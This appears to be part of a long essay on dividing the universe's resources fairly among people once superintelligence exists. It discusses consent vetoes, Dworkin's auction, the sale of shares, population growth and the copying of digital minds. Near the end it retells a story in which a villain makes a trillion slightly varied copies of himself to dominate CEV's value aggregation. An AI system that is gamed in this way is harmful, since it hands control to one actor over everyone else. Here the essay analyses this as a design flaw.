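A spiteful person can demand a lot in exchange for consenting to a bargain, but a right to a share doesn't require anyone's consent. One of Cederborg's readers gave an example with ten people who each have one cake and a button that can produce 20 more. Nine of the people, the heretics, want cake and don't want to be tortured. The tenth, a fanatic, also wants cake, but he dislikes each new cake that goes to a heretic as much as he values one of his own. He would also like to see the heretics tortured, which a second button would do.

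Suppose nothing happens unless all ten agree. The fanatic would reject two new cakes each, because by his own reckoning he would gain 2 from his cakes and lose 18 from the heretics'. He would agree to take 11 cakes and leave one for each heretic, since he would then gain 11 and lose only 9. The reader called this not especially fair, but better than a parliament in which the fanatic could threaten torture. The fanatic would veto any split that gave the heretics more than ten of the 20 cakes between them, so he gets at least half simply because he minds other people having cake.

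If each person has a right to a tenth of the new cakes, everyone gets two. The fanatic can complain about the 18 that go to heretics, but he can't block them. People can still bargain afterwards, but nobody can take a heretic's two cakes without offering something the heretic likes at least as much.

Requiring unanimous consent can also block every action. One proposed fix for the parliament keeps the random dictator but allows only Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. If changes are compared with a world without superintelligence, this rules out hell. Cederborg argues that with billions of people it rules out everything else too, because any action would make someone worse off.

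He has described two people, Gregg and Jeff, who would be enough. Both believe that an AI has a moral duty to punish heretics, and both would rather have no AI than a tolerant one, whatever anyone offered them. They define heresy differently, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Gregg or Jeff would therefore reject any change that improves anyone's life.

The reader with the cakes doubted this at first, because fanatics already trade with people they disapprove of and their views might not survive extrapolation. The reader estimated about a 20 percent chance that such people would leave no acceptable option. The reader later agreed with Cederborg about this baseline, because the mere existence of a tolerant AI makes things worse for someone like Gregg. They then suggested comparing each option with a future in which the AI exists but does nothing. Cederborg answered that some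 fanatics would tolerate an idle AI but still object to one that acted without punishing anyone.

The objectors don't have to be hateful. In another of his examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion each want an AI to restore a different temple, but the builders of the newer temple used stones from the older one. Both think an AI that restores the wrong temple is unfit to decide the fate of the world. If neither will compromise, no AI that acts will be acceptable to both.

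Such people must be rare, since they have to refuse every possible offer. But when 8 billion people each hold a veto, two such people are enough to block an agreement, and it would be rash to assume there are none.

If equal shares are a right, the allocator avoids this deadlock by overruling the objectors. It would go ahead with the division even though Gregg and Jeff would consider it worse than no AI. Economists often overrule such objectors too. Cederborg observes that economists who call a policy a Pareto improvement have usually ignored anyone who wants heretics to burn in hell.

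If equal shares are the baseline for a negotiation, everyone at least keeps an equal share when every other proposal fails. But if every claimant must approve every departure from that baseline, Gregg could veto a swap of star systems between two strangers because it would benefit a heretic. Requiring consent only from the owners making the swap would prevent that.

### Control over preferences about oneself

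Cederborg argues that an AI can be safe for individuals only if each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. His requirement concerns the AI's preferences rather than the ownership of resources, because he thinks a superintelligence that wants to hurt someone will find a way around whatever constrains it.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* gives one possible version of the rule, in which the AI ignores a preference about a person unless it counts as concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, and their delegates would have nothing to threaten anyone with. Cederborg considers this kind of influence necessary but not sufficient for safety.

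Cederborg tests the requirement on a deliberately trivial case. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would prefer him not to like it, and the AI could change him without any side effects. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while an AI that meets the requirement will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that an AI that does what a group wants, as CEV is meant to, cannot meet the requirement.

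Dave's case also shows a gap in the protection that equal shares give. Everyone already agrees on how many resources each person should get, and the dispute is about Dave's mind. If his share consisted only of stars and energy, an allocator could respect it completely and still change what he enjoys. The share therefore has to include the owner's body and mind.

Cederborg's requirement has gaps of its own. A majority could want Dave's star systems without having any preference about Dave, so the requirement might not stop them from taking the systems. The exception for well-being could also permit a great deal, including forced conversion, which people who sincerely believe that heresy leads to damnation might describe as concern for the heretic. An equal share that included body and mind would rule out both the seizure and the conversion, whatever the motive.

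The reader who gave the cake example proposed a different filter, which would strip people's extrapolated wishes of any desire for someone else to suffer. People could still want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles. Cederborg objected that no list of desires to remove would ever be complete. For example, the filter would miss someone who wanted heretics to undergo a particular treatment just because the universe would seem nicer that way, without caring whether the heretics suffered.

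Other readers questioned whether the problem will arise. One commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* expected developers to build an AI that follows instructions, partly because they would rather it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that people could later use such an AI to build one that acts for a whole group. A reviewer of his earlier post doubted that a real superintelligence's goals would be nearly as clean as the parliament's rules. Both doubts are reasonable, but neither makes the random-dictator baseline safer.

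Cederborg also applied his requirement to Roko's separate utopias, where an AI would represent each person. If Bob wanted heretics punished, Bob's AI would look for ways around the rules that protected Steve. Roko answered that the AIs enforcing the rules needn't be weaker than the ones serving individuals, and that people who live far apart seldom pursue vendettas. He also suggested preventing Bob's AI from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg took this to mean deleting a large part of people's memories, which would make it much harder to define their extrapolated volitions.

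A single allocator might not need to delete anything, because it could extrapolate Bob with all his memories and then act only on his wishes about his own life and share. Bob's hostility towards Steve would then have no effect, which would satisfy Cederborg's requirement. But the allocator would also discard Bob's kind external preferences, such as his hope that Steve does well.

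## What has to be equal, and may a share be sold?

Two shares can contain the same mass, or the same number of galaxies, and be worth very different amounts to their owners. An allocator therefore needs a way to compare shares before it can make them equal. It also has to decide whether owners may sell their shares, because unrestricted sales could quickly make the division unequal.

### Why equal mass is not equal value

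The expansion of the universe limits what an owner can do with a distant galaxy. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light might reach it, but Earth could be out of reach by the time the probe arrived. Light leaving today can travel only a limited distance, and a round trip has to fit within the same limit, so each leg can cover only half that distance. A sphere with half the radius has one-eighth of the volume, so nothing, not even a message, could ever return from about seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies.

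Someone who wants to found a new civilisation may not mind receiving a galaxy too distant for contact with Earth, but someone who wants to stay in touch with relatives here would find it useless, however large it was. Arrival time also matters, because a galaxy a few million light-years away could be in use billions of years before the farthest ones, while more of its stars were still burning.

Earth is the extreme case. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on wealth after superintelligence, predicts that anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth and authentic works of art, will become much more valuable if humanity multiplies and spreads through space.

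Philosophers face the same difficulty when they propose dividing the Earth's natural resources equally. Brown argues in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* that nobody can apply this principle without a method for comparing bundles of different resources. The best-known method comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

### Dworkin's auction

In *What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources* (1981), Dworkin imagined castaways on a desert island that nobody owns. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2022) points out that Dworkin, unlike John Locke, did not assume there would be enough for people to take whatever they wanted. Under his proposed "envy test", a division is equal only if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own. Despite its name, the test concerns what people would choose, not how they feel.

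Passing the envy test isn't enough. An allocator could turn the whole universe into computers and give everyone an identical block. Nobody would prefer another person's block, but someone who wanted stars left untouched would have nothing they cared about. Dworkin makes the same point with an example in which someone trades everything on an island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then divides those equally.

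His solution was an auction. Every castaway gets the same number of clamshells, which are useless except as money. An auctioneer sets a price for each lot and adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer. Castaways can ask to split a lot or change their bids. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes the procedure as ending only when nobody wants to repeat it. The result passes the envy test because anyone who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it with their own clamshells.

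Suppose Ruth and Omar are dividing 100 star systems of equal mass. Ten are near Earth, and 90 are too far away for anything to be sent back. Ruth wants to live near Earth and has no use for the distant systems. Omar wants as much matter as possible and doesn't care where it is. The table compares three divisions by how many systems Ruth and Omar can each use.

| Division | Ruth's systems | Omar's systems | Useful to Ruth | Useful to Omar |
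|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, with bad luck for Ruth | 50 distant | 10 near, 40 distant | 0 | 50 |
| Identical halves | 5 near, 45 distant | 5 near, 45 distant | 5 | 50 |
| Auction | 10 near | 90 distant | 10 | 90 |

In the auction, Ruth and Omar each have 100 clamshells. Ruth spends all of hers on the ten near systems, at ten clamshells each. Omar buys the 90 distant systems for about 1.1 clamshells each. Each could have afforded the other's bundle, but neither wants to swap. Their shares are equal in purchasing power even though Omar ends up with nine times as much matter, and both do better than they would with identical halves.

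Other people's wishes determine the prices. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explains that the value of a share in this theory reflects how much other people lose by going without it. If Ruth were bidding against nine people like Omar, she could still buy all ten near systems. If eight others shared her taste and only Omar differed, the near systems would cost 90 clamshells each and Ruth could afford just over one. Dissenters who want what nobody else wants would therefore do very well.

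A dissenter who wants something popular, such as a holy site on Earth, has much less protection. A hostile majority could buy the site out of spite. If 99 people contributed two clamshells each, they could outbid one person who had 100. The dissenter would keep the 100 clamshells to spend elsewhere but would lose the site. The allocator could prevent this by ignoring bids that come from external preferences, if it could identify them.

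An allocator that knew everyone's extrapolated volition could calculate the prices without holding an auction. But suitable prices may not exist. If two people want the same indivisible object more than anything else, both will bid everything they have for it.

### People with costlier needs

Equal numbers of clamshells would not be enough for someone like Ackerman's settler with a disability, who needed extra manna. Someone born blind might prefer a neighbour's situation to their own, and no number of clamshells would buy the neighbour's eyesight. Dworkin dealt with this by imagining an insurance market and asking how much cover people would buy if everyone had the same chance of becoming blind. The community would collect the premiums as a tax and pay them to people who are blind.

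Suppose one claimant in 100 needs two shares to live as well as the others live on one. If people would insure fully against this need, each would contribute 1 percent of a share. The premiums would add up to one share, so the person with the greater need would have 1.99 shares and everyone else would have 0.99.

A superintelligence could presumably cure blindness, but other differences might remain. Someone who insists on living in a biological body could need far more energy for each year of life than someone content to live inside a computer. Dworkin would compensate people for bad luck but not for expensive tastes, and it isn't obvious whether needing a biological body is bad luck or an expensive taste. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) recounts that he wanted a division to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", meaning that it should reflect people's decisions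 to save or spend but not the abilities they were born with.

He also based the cover on what the average person would buy. A dissenter with a rare need might get nothing because hardly anyone else would have thought to insure against it.

G. A. Cohen and Amartya Sen both criticised Dworkin's theory. Cohen wanted to compensate people for expensive tastes they couldn't help having. Sen thought equality should concern what people are able to do and be, since some people can do much less than others with the same resources. Dworkin replied to both in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), and the philosopher Matthew Clayton discusses that reply.

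Another option is to make people's welfare equal. Arneson's *Dworkin versus equality of welfare* describes this as moving resources between people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal. That would help the blind castaway, but it would also reward people for having aims that are hard to satisfy. If a claimant would be miserable unless every galaxy stayed wild, the allocator might have to keep taking resources from everyone else until they were as miserable as the claimant.

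### Aims with a limit and aims without one

Some aims are satiable, meaning they need only a limited amount of resources. A family that wants to live in a quiet valley and follow the customs of a small religion could do so with a tiny fraction of one star's energy, and a second galaxy would add nothing. An aim is insatiable if more resources always help achieve it. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible to exist could create about twice as many with twice the matter and energy.

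If a satiable aim needs an amount s of resources, an equal share satisfies it completely whenever R/N is at least s. If an aim's success grows in proportion to resources, one share achieves only 1/N of what all the resources would achieve. With 8 billion claimants, the same share could give the family in the valley everything they want but give the person who wants more happy beings only one eight-billionth of the best possible result.

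This difference also affects how much people value a guarantee. A one-in-N chance of controlling everything would produce, on average, as many happy beings as a guaranteed share of R/N, so someone who cares only about that average would have no reason to prefer the share. But the family would be foolish to take the gamble, because they would almost certainly lose a home that already gives them all they want.

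*If stars were given out today* suggests that, with the whole reachable universe to divide, it is hard to imagine anyone's appetites going unsatisfied. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, agrees that a bigger mansion soon stops adding much, but argues that length of life may be an exception. Living and thinking use up negentropy, roughly the capacity to do useful work, and 1,000 galaxies contain about 1,000 times as much of it as one. The critique therefore describes the owner of one galaxy as sentenced to die roughly 1,000 times sooner than the owner of 1,000.

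Even the shorter life would be very long. The Sun will release about 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime. A mind using 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, could live on that for more than 10³⁵ years if it could store the energy. That might satisfy some people, but others might always want another year or a larger mind. Nobody knows how common each preference would be after extrapolation. If nearly everyone would want more without limit, equal shares would leave nearly everyone far short of what they wanted, and dissenters would do no worse than the majority.

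### The case for letting people sell

Trade could help people with both kinds of aim. Suppose 99 people each need only a tenth of their share, and one person wants as many happy beings as possible. If the 99 sold the rest to that person, the buyer would control 90.1 of the 100 shares, and the sellers could still do everything they had wanted to do with their shares. The buyer would have to offer something in return, such as land on Earth. People would also have to complete many of these deals before distance made them hard to enforce.

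Radio frequencies provide a modest precedent for equal shares that can be sold. Foresight Institute's *Space development property rights legal considerations* describes an international conference that gave countries equal slots regardless of size, which left small countries with bandwidth they could sell. It calls this a terrible way to divide a common resource, partly because it is unclear why countries should count as equals. Dividing resources equally among people avoids that objection.

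LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends markets and freedom of contract for the far future, and compares today's fears of extreme inequality with Karl Marx's predictions. Marx expected falling wages and concentrated wealth to lead to a crisis, but wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. LawAI credits these improvements to the same liberal institutions that helped produce industrial growth.

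That history may not repeat. Astral Codex Ten reports an argument that modern democracies share wealth partly because their national power depends on a productive workforce. If AI did all the work, governments would lose that reason to keep ordinary people prosperous.

### The comparison with Russian vouchers

The July 2026 critique objects that *AI 2040* lets people exchange their claims to space for assets on Earth when nothing forces it to. Its author compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the author, ordinary Russians received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade control had passed to a few people.

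The author also doubts that being rich by today's standards would make permanent inequality harmless. More wealth can remove one cause of early death and reveal another. Few people in rich countries now die of famine or plague, but some still die because they are homeless or can't get medicine.

Dworkin's auction helps explain what is wrong with the plan. His castaways start with equal numbers of clamshells, but buyers in *AI 2040* would also bring wealth from before the division. A rule could therefore let people trade claims to space for other claims to space, but not for that earlier wealth. Ruth and Omar could still swap near systems for distant ones, but a billionaire couldn't use an old fortune to buy both.

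The critique proposes a stricter rule, at least for the resources that determine how long people can live. Owners could not sell their shares, use them as security for loans or lease them for a thousand years. The author points out that the law already forbids people to sell their organs or themselves, and that Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits.

The ban would protect a dissenter from fraud, desperation and pressure to sell. But it could also leave Ruth with 2.5 galaxies she can't use and no way to exchange them for a small plot near Earth. It would therefore work much better after an auction than after a division by mass. The author expects nearly everyone to find some use for a share, such as mining it and sending the output home, but most reachable galaxies are too far away for that.

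Extrapolation could make a ban on selling shares less necessary, since it would prevent sales that rest on false beliefs. But an allocator might still approve a permanent sale that the owner would regret a million years later, after their values had changed.

One commenter on the critique argued that great inequality also tends to grow, because the rich can use their property to get favourable laws and take more from everyone else. Whether this threatens a dissenter depends on who enforces the division. If the allocator were incorruptible, someone who bought 1,000 galaxies would gain no power over how the next one was allocated. If human governments could still change the rules, the buyer might influence those governments.

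### Would most people sell?

UmamiCuboid, a commenter on *AI 2040*, doubted that people with only a mild interest in space would sell their claims, or even be able to. They argued that giving everyone a claim would flood the market, and that there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

How many people could be bought out depends heavily on the price of a share. If each person wanted $1 million, the world's entire wealth today, about $450 trillion, could buy out 450 million people, or fewer than 6 percent. At $25,000 each, all 8 billion shares would cost $200 trillion. People with more than $1 million together own slightly more than that, so they could in principle buy every share.

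Sellers in *AI 2040* would probably be in a stronger position than Russians were in the 1990s, when their economy was collapsing. *Introducing Plan A* describes a yearly payment to every citizen that reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. People with that income wouldn't need to sell a galaxy to pay for food or medicine. But some might value distant galaxies so little that they would sell anyway, and buyers would be richer too.

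If UmamiCuboid is right, free sale would concentrate ownership less than feared in the critique, and a ban on sales would prevent fewer useful trades. A dissenter could refuse to sell under either rule, but free sale would still affect them if all their neighbours sold to one buyer, particularly if the dissenter relied on those neighbours for company or trade.

### Leaving some resources for later

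The critique also suggests dividing only the resources within 1,000 light-years of Earth at first. A later competition or civic process would allocate the next 1,000 light-years, and so on outward. Like the staged release in the *AI 2040* supplement, this would leave time to correct mistakes.

The first round would be tiny by cosmic standards. There are roughly ten million stars within 1,000 light-years, so about 800 people would share each one. Each share could still provide far more energy than all of humanity uses today, and would probably satisfy a dissenter who just wanted to live differently. It would do very little for someone with insatiable aims, who would have to depend on the later rounds.

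Those rounds could also favour people who had used their first share to make themselves more capable. The author thinks an adjustment could keep the contest fair. A commenter worried that people would clone themselves to get more, and the author suggested counting all the clones as one person.

The greater danger for a dissenter is that a "civic process" could be a majority vote. The guarantee would then cover only the first 1,000 light-years, and the majority could take everything beyond that. Dividing each new region equally would avoid this, and would also give another share to people who had sold their first too cheaply.

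## What happens to the shares when the population grows?

A population that grows by 1 percent a year for 1,000 years becomes about 21,000 times as large. If the allocator redivides the resources as people arrive, each share shrinks by the same factor. Someone who began with 250 billion stars would have about 12 million left after 1,000 years and one after about 2,640 years.

Those figures assume that people can already use the whole reachable universe. In 1,000 years, probes could reach at most the ten million or so stars within 1,000 light-years of Earth. A population that started at 8 billion would by then have grown to about 170 trillion, so about 17 million people would share each star. Better probes wouldn't help for long, because the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population growing by a steady percentage eventually grows faster than that.

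Actual growth may be much slower. At 0.1 percent a year, the population would grow less than threefold in 1,000 years, and a falling population would make every share larger. But the division has to last for millions of years, so it needs a rule for newcomers that works at any birth rate.

### Three rules and two families

The allocator could count people once and keep that list of claimants fixed, so that anyone who arrives later gets only what an owner chooses to give them. It could keep redividing the resources, so that every living person always has R/N. Or it could make parents give each child a share out of their own, so that nobody else loses anything.

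Suppose two founders each hold 100 units and, for simplicity, every child has one parent. In the first family each person has one child, and in the second each person has four. Five generations later, when the earlier generations have died, the first family has one living member and the second has 1,024.

| Rule | The only descendant in the first family | Each of the 1,024 in the second | Second family's total |
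|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 100, if each owner left everything to their child | Anything from 0 to 100, depending on the wills | 100 |
| Redivision | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | 199.8 |
| Endowment by parents, split equally among children | 100 | About 0.1 | 100 |

Redivision treats all 1,025 people alike, but the first family's control falls from half of everything to about a thousandth. If that family had been keeping its star systems wild, it would lose nearly all of them without anyone voting against it. Endowment by parents protects the first family completely, but it leaves each member of the second with a thousandth of what the first family's only descendant has, and none of them chose their ancestors. A fixed list can be even harsher, since an owner may leave everything to one child.

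Redivision also rewards having children. In a world of 8 billion claimants, a new child shrinks each parent's share by about one eight-billionth and brings the family a whole extra share. A group that starts as 1 percent of humanity and grows by 1 percent a year, while everyone else's numbers stay the same, would be 99.5 percent of humanity after 1,000 years. Today's majority could therefore be the ones who lose out.

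Low average birth rates are only weak evidence against long-run population growth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that evolution would tend to favour people disposed to have larger families when they are prosperous. If even a few groups have that disposition and pass it on, their growth rate will eventually become that of the whole population.

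### Why newcomers might have an equal claim

The left-libertarian philosopher Hillel Steiner thinks that people fully own themselves but have equal claims to natural resources, because nobody made those resources. A 1996 review of his book *An Essay on Rights* describes the result as a radical redistribution in each generation, with every person receiving an equal share of natural resources, or its value in money, on reaching adulthood. Steiner denies that people have a natural right to leave property to their heirs, so the resources of the dead become available to the living.

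This argument applies even more strongly to stars than to farmland. Nobody alive today made the Andromeda galaxy, and being alive on the day of the count does not seem to give someone a better claim to it than a person who comes into existence 1,000 years later.

The economist Nicolaus Tideman adds an argument from Thomas Jefferson. If an occupant's debts could bind whoever had the land next, one person could use up several generations' worth of its produce, and the land would belong to the dead. Tideman (2006), in *Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities*, concludes that a society can change how it assigns land, and that the assignment gives nobody the kind of permanent personal entitlement that a fixed list would create.

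But Jefferson's argument depends on owners dying. Bostrom and colleagues think that a superintelligence might soon free people from ageing and most accidents. The first owners could then still be alive after a million years, and newcomers couldn't complain that the dead were ruling them. Hardly anyone would leave an estate, so Steiner's scheme would also lose its main source of funds, and each newcomer's share would have to come from someone still using it.

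Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, work out what happens when generations overlap like this. They start with ten people and natural resources worth 90 units, so each person may hold 9 units. If natural forces then bring another 20 people into existence, the fair share falls to 3 units, and anyone with more must give up the excess or pay compensation. They divide resources per person and reject the view, which the philosopher Axel Gosseries tentatively held, that each generation should get an equal amount whatever its size. On that view, the first ten people could use half of everything and leave the next 20 to share the rest.

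The part about natural forces is crucial. When somebody chooses to create the newcomer, Steiner and Vallentyne reach a different answer.

### Should parents pay?

In *Equal Justice* (1991), Eric Rakowski argues that a new child's share should come from its parents. He writes that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control," in a passage that later writers often return to (quoted in Elford, *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*, 2023). Particular people are responsible for a child's existence, and Rakowski asks what right two people have to make everyone else accept less than a fair share after a just division.

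Steiner and Vallentyne defend a similar position with an example. Two people are entitled to 30 units each. If one of them used up 20 units, he couldn't demand half of the remaining 40, because each person has a right to an equal initial share, not to repeated equalisation. If he instead has a child, he can't demand that all three people take 20 units each. The other original owner keeps 30, the child gets 30, and the parent has nothing.

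One of the main defenders of equal claims to nature doesn't support redividing shares when people choose to have children. His principle implies that the newcomer is owed a share but doesn't settle who must provide it. This is also the best reply to anyone who infers redivision directly from equal claims.

The best reply to Rakowski appeals to the children's own rights. Wealth and Want, a website on land and taxation, considers a case in which the children of a fast-growing nation ask for more of the world's land rent than their parents had. The site argues that it would be unjust to tell them to make do with less because their parents had too many children, since people's rights to natural opportunities don't depend on the size of their family.

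Rakowski's rule survives this objection only if the parents can provide the child's full share, because the child then gets as much as anyone. In the two-family case, the second founder's four children would be entitled to 100 units each, but their parent has only 100 to give. Steiner and Vallentyne say that other people must provide the fair share if the parents cannot be made to. But if the first founder had to help meet the missing 300 units of claims, the second founder could still dilute the first one's share by having more children than he could provide for. Making parents provide the shares therefore protects a small family only if the allocator acts before the children exist or lets them receive less than a full share afterwards.

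Elford reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti. Rakowski says sharing the cost would leave non-parents with less than their fair shares, but that assumes a fair share doesn't shrink when more people arrive, which is the point in dispute.

### Do children cost other people anything?

Casal and Williams (2004), in *Equality of resources and procreative justice*, use Dworkin's auction, in which prices reflect what other people give up, to argue for charging parents. They hold that people should be free to decide how many children to have, but that the resources for those children should ideally come only from the parents' share. In a related paper, they compare Louis, Dworkin's character who deliberately acquires expensive tastes and then asks for extra resources to satisfy them, to parents who want others to contribute.

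The complaint against sharing is weaker when children also benefit other people, as they can by growing up to work and pay for services that everyone uses. A birth that brings such benefits doesn't necessarily leave others worse off.

That exception would matter less after superintelligence. If machines do nearly all the work, an additional person adds little to anyone's income but still claims as many stars as everybody else. New people might still be welcome as friends, artists or fellow believers. A dissenting community of a few thousand might badly want more members, but the majority would not benefit from them. It would be reasonable to let the community pool its shares to endow those children, and odd to charge the majority for them.

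Elford replies to Casal and Williams that imposing a cost on someone needn't be unfair to them. If Abi applies for a job and Isobel then applies too, Abi's chances fall through no choice of her own, but she has no complaint, since both were equally free to apply. In the same way, non-parents who help to pay for other people's children could have had children themselves. Elford adds that sharing the cost of children devotes resources to new people rather than to the parents' own lives, whereas paying for Louis's tastes would devote more resources to Louis's own life. He doesn't conclude that everybody should share the cost, only that those who want to charge parents need a separate argument about which costs people may impose on one another.

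His argument requires an equal opportunity to have children, including equal burdens and benefits, which some dissenters wouldn't have. A celibate religious order could match its neighbours' population growth only by giving up the way of life its shares were meant to protect. The purpose of the guarantee also provides the kind of separate argument Elford asks for, because a share that other people can shrink by having children gives a dissenter little security. This gives the celibate order a good reason to prefer that children's shares come out of their parents', though it doesn't help someone who inherits only a thousandth of a share.

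### Setting something aside

A reserve could soften the conflict. The allocator would hold back a fraction of all resources and use it to give each newcomer the same share as the first claimants. If it held back half, each of the first 8 billion people would get 1.25 galaxies, and the reserve could provide for another 8 billion. At 1 percent growth with no deaths, the reserve would run out in about 70 years.

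Holding back a larger reserve makes it last longer, but each further thousandfold cut in the size of a share adds only about 700 years. With 99.9 percent in reserve, the first claimants would get 250 million stars each and the reserve would last about 700 years. With 99.9999 percent in reserve, they would get 250,000 stars each and it would last about 1,400 years. The family in the quiet valley would hardly notice such a cut, but the person who wants as many happy beings as possible would lose nearly everything they could have achieved.

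Steiner and Vallentyne avoid this problem by assuming that the number of people who will ever live is finite and known. The allocator can then work out everyone's share in advance. If the number of future people is unlimited, dividing a finite universe equally among them gives each person nothing.

A reserve could also lose value while it waited. Steiner and Vallentyne consider two people who live at different times in a world that is slowly cooling by itself. Both value the lost warmth at 100 units of oil, and there are exactly 100 units. John Locke held that anyone who takes natural resources must leave "enough and as good" for others. Gosseries interprets this rule as allowing the first person to use 50 units, since that person didn't cause the cooling, but Gosseries recognises that this is implausible. Steiner and Vallentyne would leave all 100 for the second person. On their view, an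 allocator should give later people extra resources to make up for stars that have burnt out and galaxies that the expansion of the universe has carried out of reach. The loss is tiny over 1,000 years, at most about 4,000 galaxies out of 20 billion, but it could be large over billions of years. The allocator could reduce it by sending probes early to hold the reserved galaxies for their future owners.

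The alternative is to require a minimum endowment before anyone may have a child. If the minimum is m, a universe with resources R can hold at most R/m people. A minimum of 1 unit would cap the second family at 100 living members, each five times as well off as under redivision. A minimum of a full initial share, as in Steiner and Vallentyne's example, would allow each owner to replace themselves only once.

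Choosing the minimum means deciding how well a new person's life must go. Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, lists several possible standards, including a life that is barely worth living, one that meets basic needs, a decent life and an average one. He argues that parents as such owe their child only a life worth living, because everyone shares a general duty to promote equality, which covers the rest. But he also thinks parents owe it to other people not to let the new child reduce what those people are entitled to. An allocator that adopted only the duty to the child might permit an enormous population in which each person has very little.

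### Population policy after superintelligence

Bostrom and colleagues arrive at the idea of a minimum endowment for practical reasons. Rich countries today let people have as many children as they can, and the state supports children whose parents don't support them. This system would collapse if some parents could create any number of children and kept wanting more. Bostrom and colleagues are thinking mainly of digital minds, which could reproduce very quickly by being copied, but they expect biological populations to face the same problem over longer periods.

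Societies would then have to either make would-be parents meet certain conditions first or risk a Malthusian outcome, in which average income falls almost to subsistence. Under that outcome, vast numbers of new beings might get just enough to keep them working and die as soon as they stopped being cost-effective. Bostrom and colleagues think it would be better to set conditions, especially if the most productive future workers have little joy in their lives.

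For example, they suggest that anyone who wants to create a new mind should first set aside enough to give it an adequate quality of life without further help. While the world economy is still growing, society could also permit some progeny without an endowment, provided the population grew no faster than the economy. This allowance would be generous at first, but it would have to end when the economy stopped growing, as it eventually must with a finite stock of matter and energy.

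The paper applies similar reasoning to votes. If every new person gets a vote, a group can win elections by multiplying. One remedy is to split a parent's voting rights with the child, so that the voting power of each "clan" stays constant. In the two-family case, the only descendant of the first founder would have as many votes as 1,024 cousins combined. That would prevent a fast-growing group from outvoting a slow-growing one, but most of the cousins would consider it undemocratic.

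Population controls also carry a danger for dissenters, because whoever grants permission to have children can refuse it to an unpopular group. A rule that depends only on the endowment is harder to abuse than a licence that depends on officials' judgment. But it would still favour families with large holdings, so after a few generations it might bar many people from having children because of their grandparents' choices.

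### When to take the count

Each of these rules needs an initial list of shareholders, and someone has to choose its date. CEV, as Arbital describes it, already makes such a choice by extrapolating only existing humans. But later people lose less from that choice than they would from a list that also determined who owns the stars.

Bostrom and colleagues argue for counting everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence because it could kill all of them, whether or not they had agreed to it. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who had never heard of AI would share the risk, so fairness requires that she get some of the benefit if things go well. This is a good argument for including her, but it doesn't show that her share should equal everyone else's, or that people who arrive later should get nothing. The paper's principle extends to anyone the transition could harm, which might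 include some of those later people.

Under a fixed list, a person's claim would depend on the date of the count. About 360,000 babies are born each day, so holding the count a day earlier would leave that many without a claim. An old man who died the day after the count could leave 2.5 galaxies to his grandchildren, while one who died the day before would leave none. Announcing a future date would also give people a strong reason to have children before it. A past date would remove that incentive but exclude children born between that date and the announcement.

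The date of the count matters less if parents give shares to their children, but it still matters a lot. A couple with four children on that date would have six shares among six people, while a couple whose four children were born later would have only two shares among six. If shares were continually redivided, both families would soon hold the same amount.

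## What happens when digital minds can be copied?

Suppose three people agree to share a pie equally. Before anyone cuts it, one of them splits into two people, so each of the four gets a quarter. Those two then merge back into one person, who has half the pie.

A digital mind might be able to do this with a share of the universe. Suppose N claimants have equal shares and the allocator redivides everything whenever the number changes. If one claimant becomes k instances (separate copies of one mind, including the original) and each instance counts, there are N − 1 + k claimants, and that person's group holds this fraction of the resources:

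k/(N − 1 + k)

For the pie, N is 3 and k is 2, which gives one-half. With 8 billion claimants, a single extra copy makes almost no difference, but copies can copy themselves. After 30 doublings, the group would hold about 12 percent of everything. It would hold about 52 percent after 33 doublings and more than 99 percent after 40. Shares would still be equal, but after 40 doublings each would contain about 1.8 billion stars instead of 250 billion.

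A family that started with one person and grew by 1 percent a year would take about 2,300 years to double in size 33 times. A digital mind whose copies doubled in number every day would take less than five weeks.

If everyone made the same number of copies, no group would gain, because each person and their copies would together still hold 1/N. But if a religious community refused to copy its members while others copied theirs, its share would shrink as the celibate order's would, and much sooner.

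### A trillion copies in a compressed file

A short story on LessWrong in 2010 applied this idea to CEV. In 2045, a villain called Dr. Evil learns that his rivals will start CEV in a week. He can scan his brain and run it as software, but he has room to store only a few hundred copies. A trillion identical copies would compress into little more space than one, but CEV might count them as one person. He therefore gives each copy a slightly different experience before adding it to the compressed file. If CEV weights every human mind equally, the rest of humanity ends up with less than 1 percent of the influence.

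Some readers hoped that extrapolation would make Dr. Evil good, but he might still be evil after reflection. Others pointed out that CEV looks for agreement and doesn't just count votes, but a trillion minds that want the same thing could look like very strong agreement.

Another reader thought the plan would backfire, because Dr. Evil would be creating a trillion rivals who all wanted to rule. This is true of selfish aims, but copying helps people who care about a cause. After 33 doublings, each instance would have less than half of the original share, so someone who wanted a large private estate would be worse off. But the copies of someone who wanted star systems left wild could together protect 52 percent of them.

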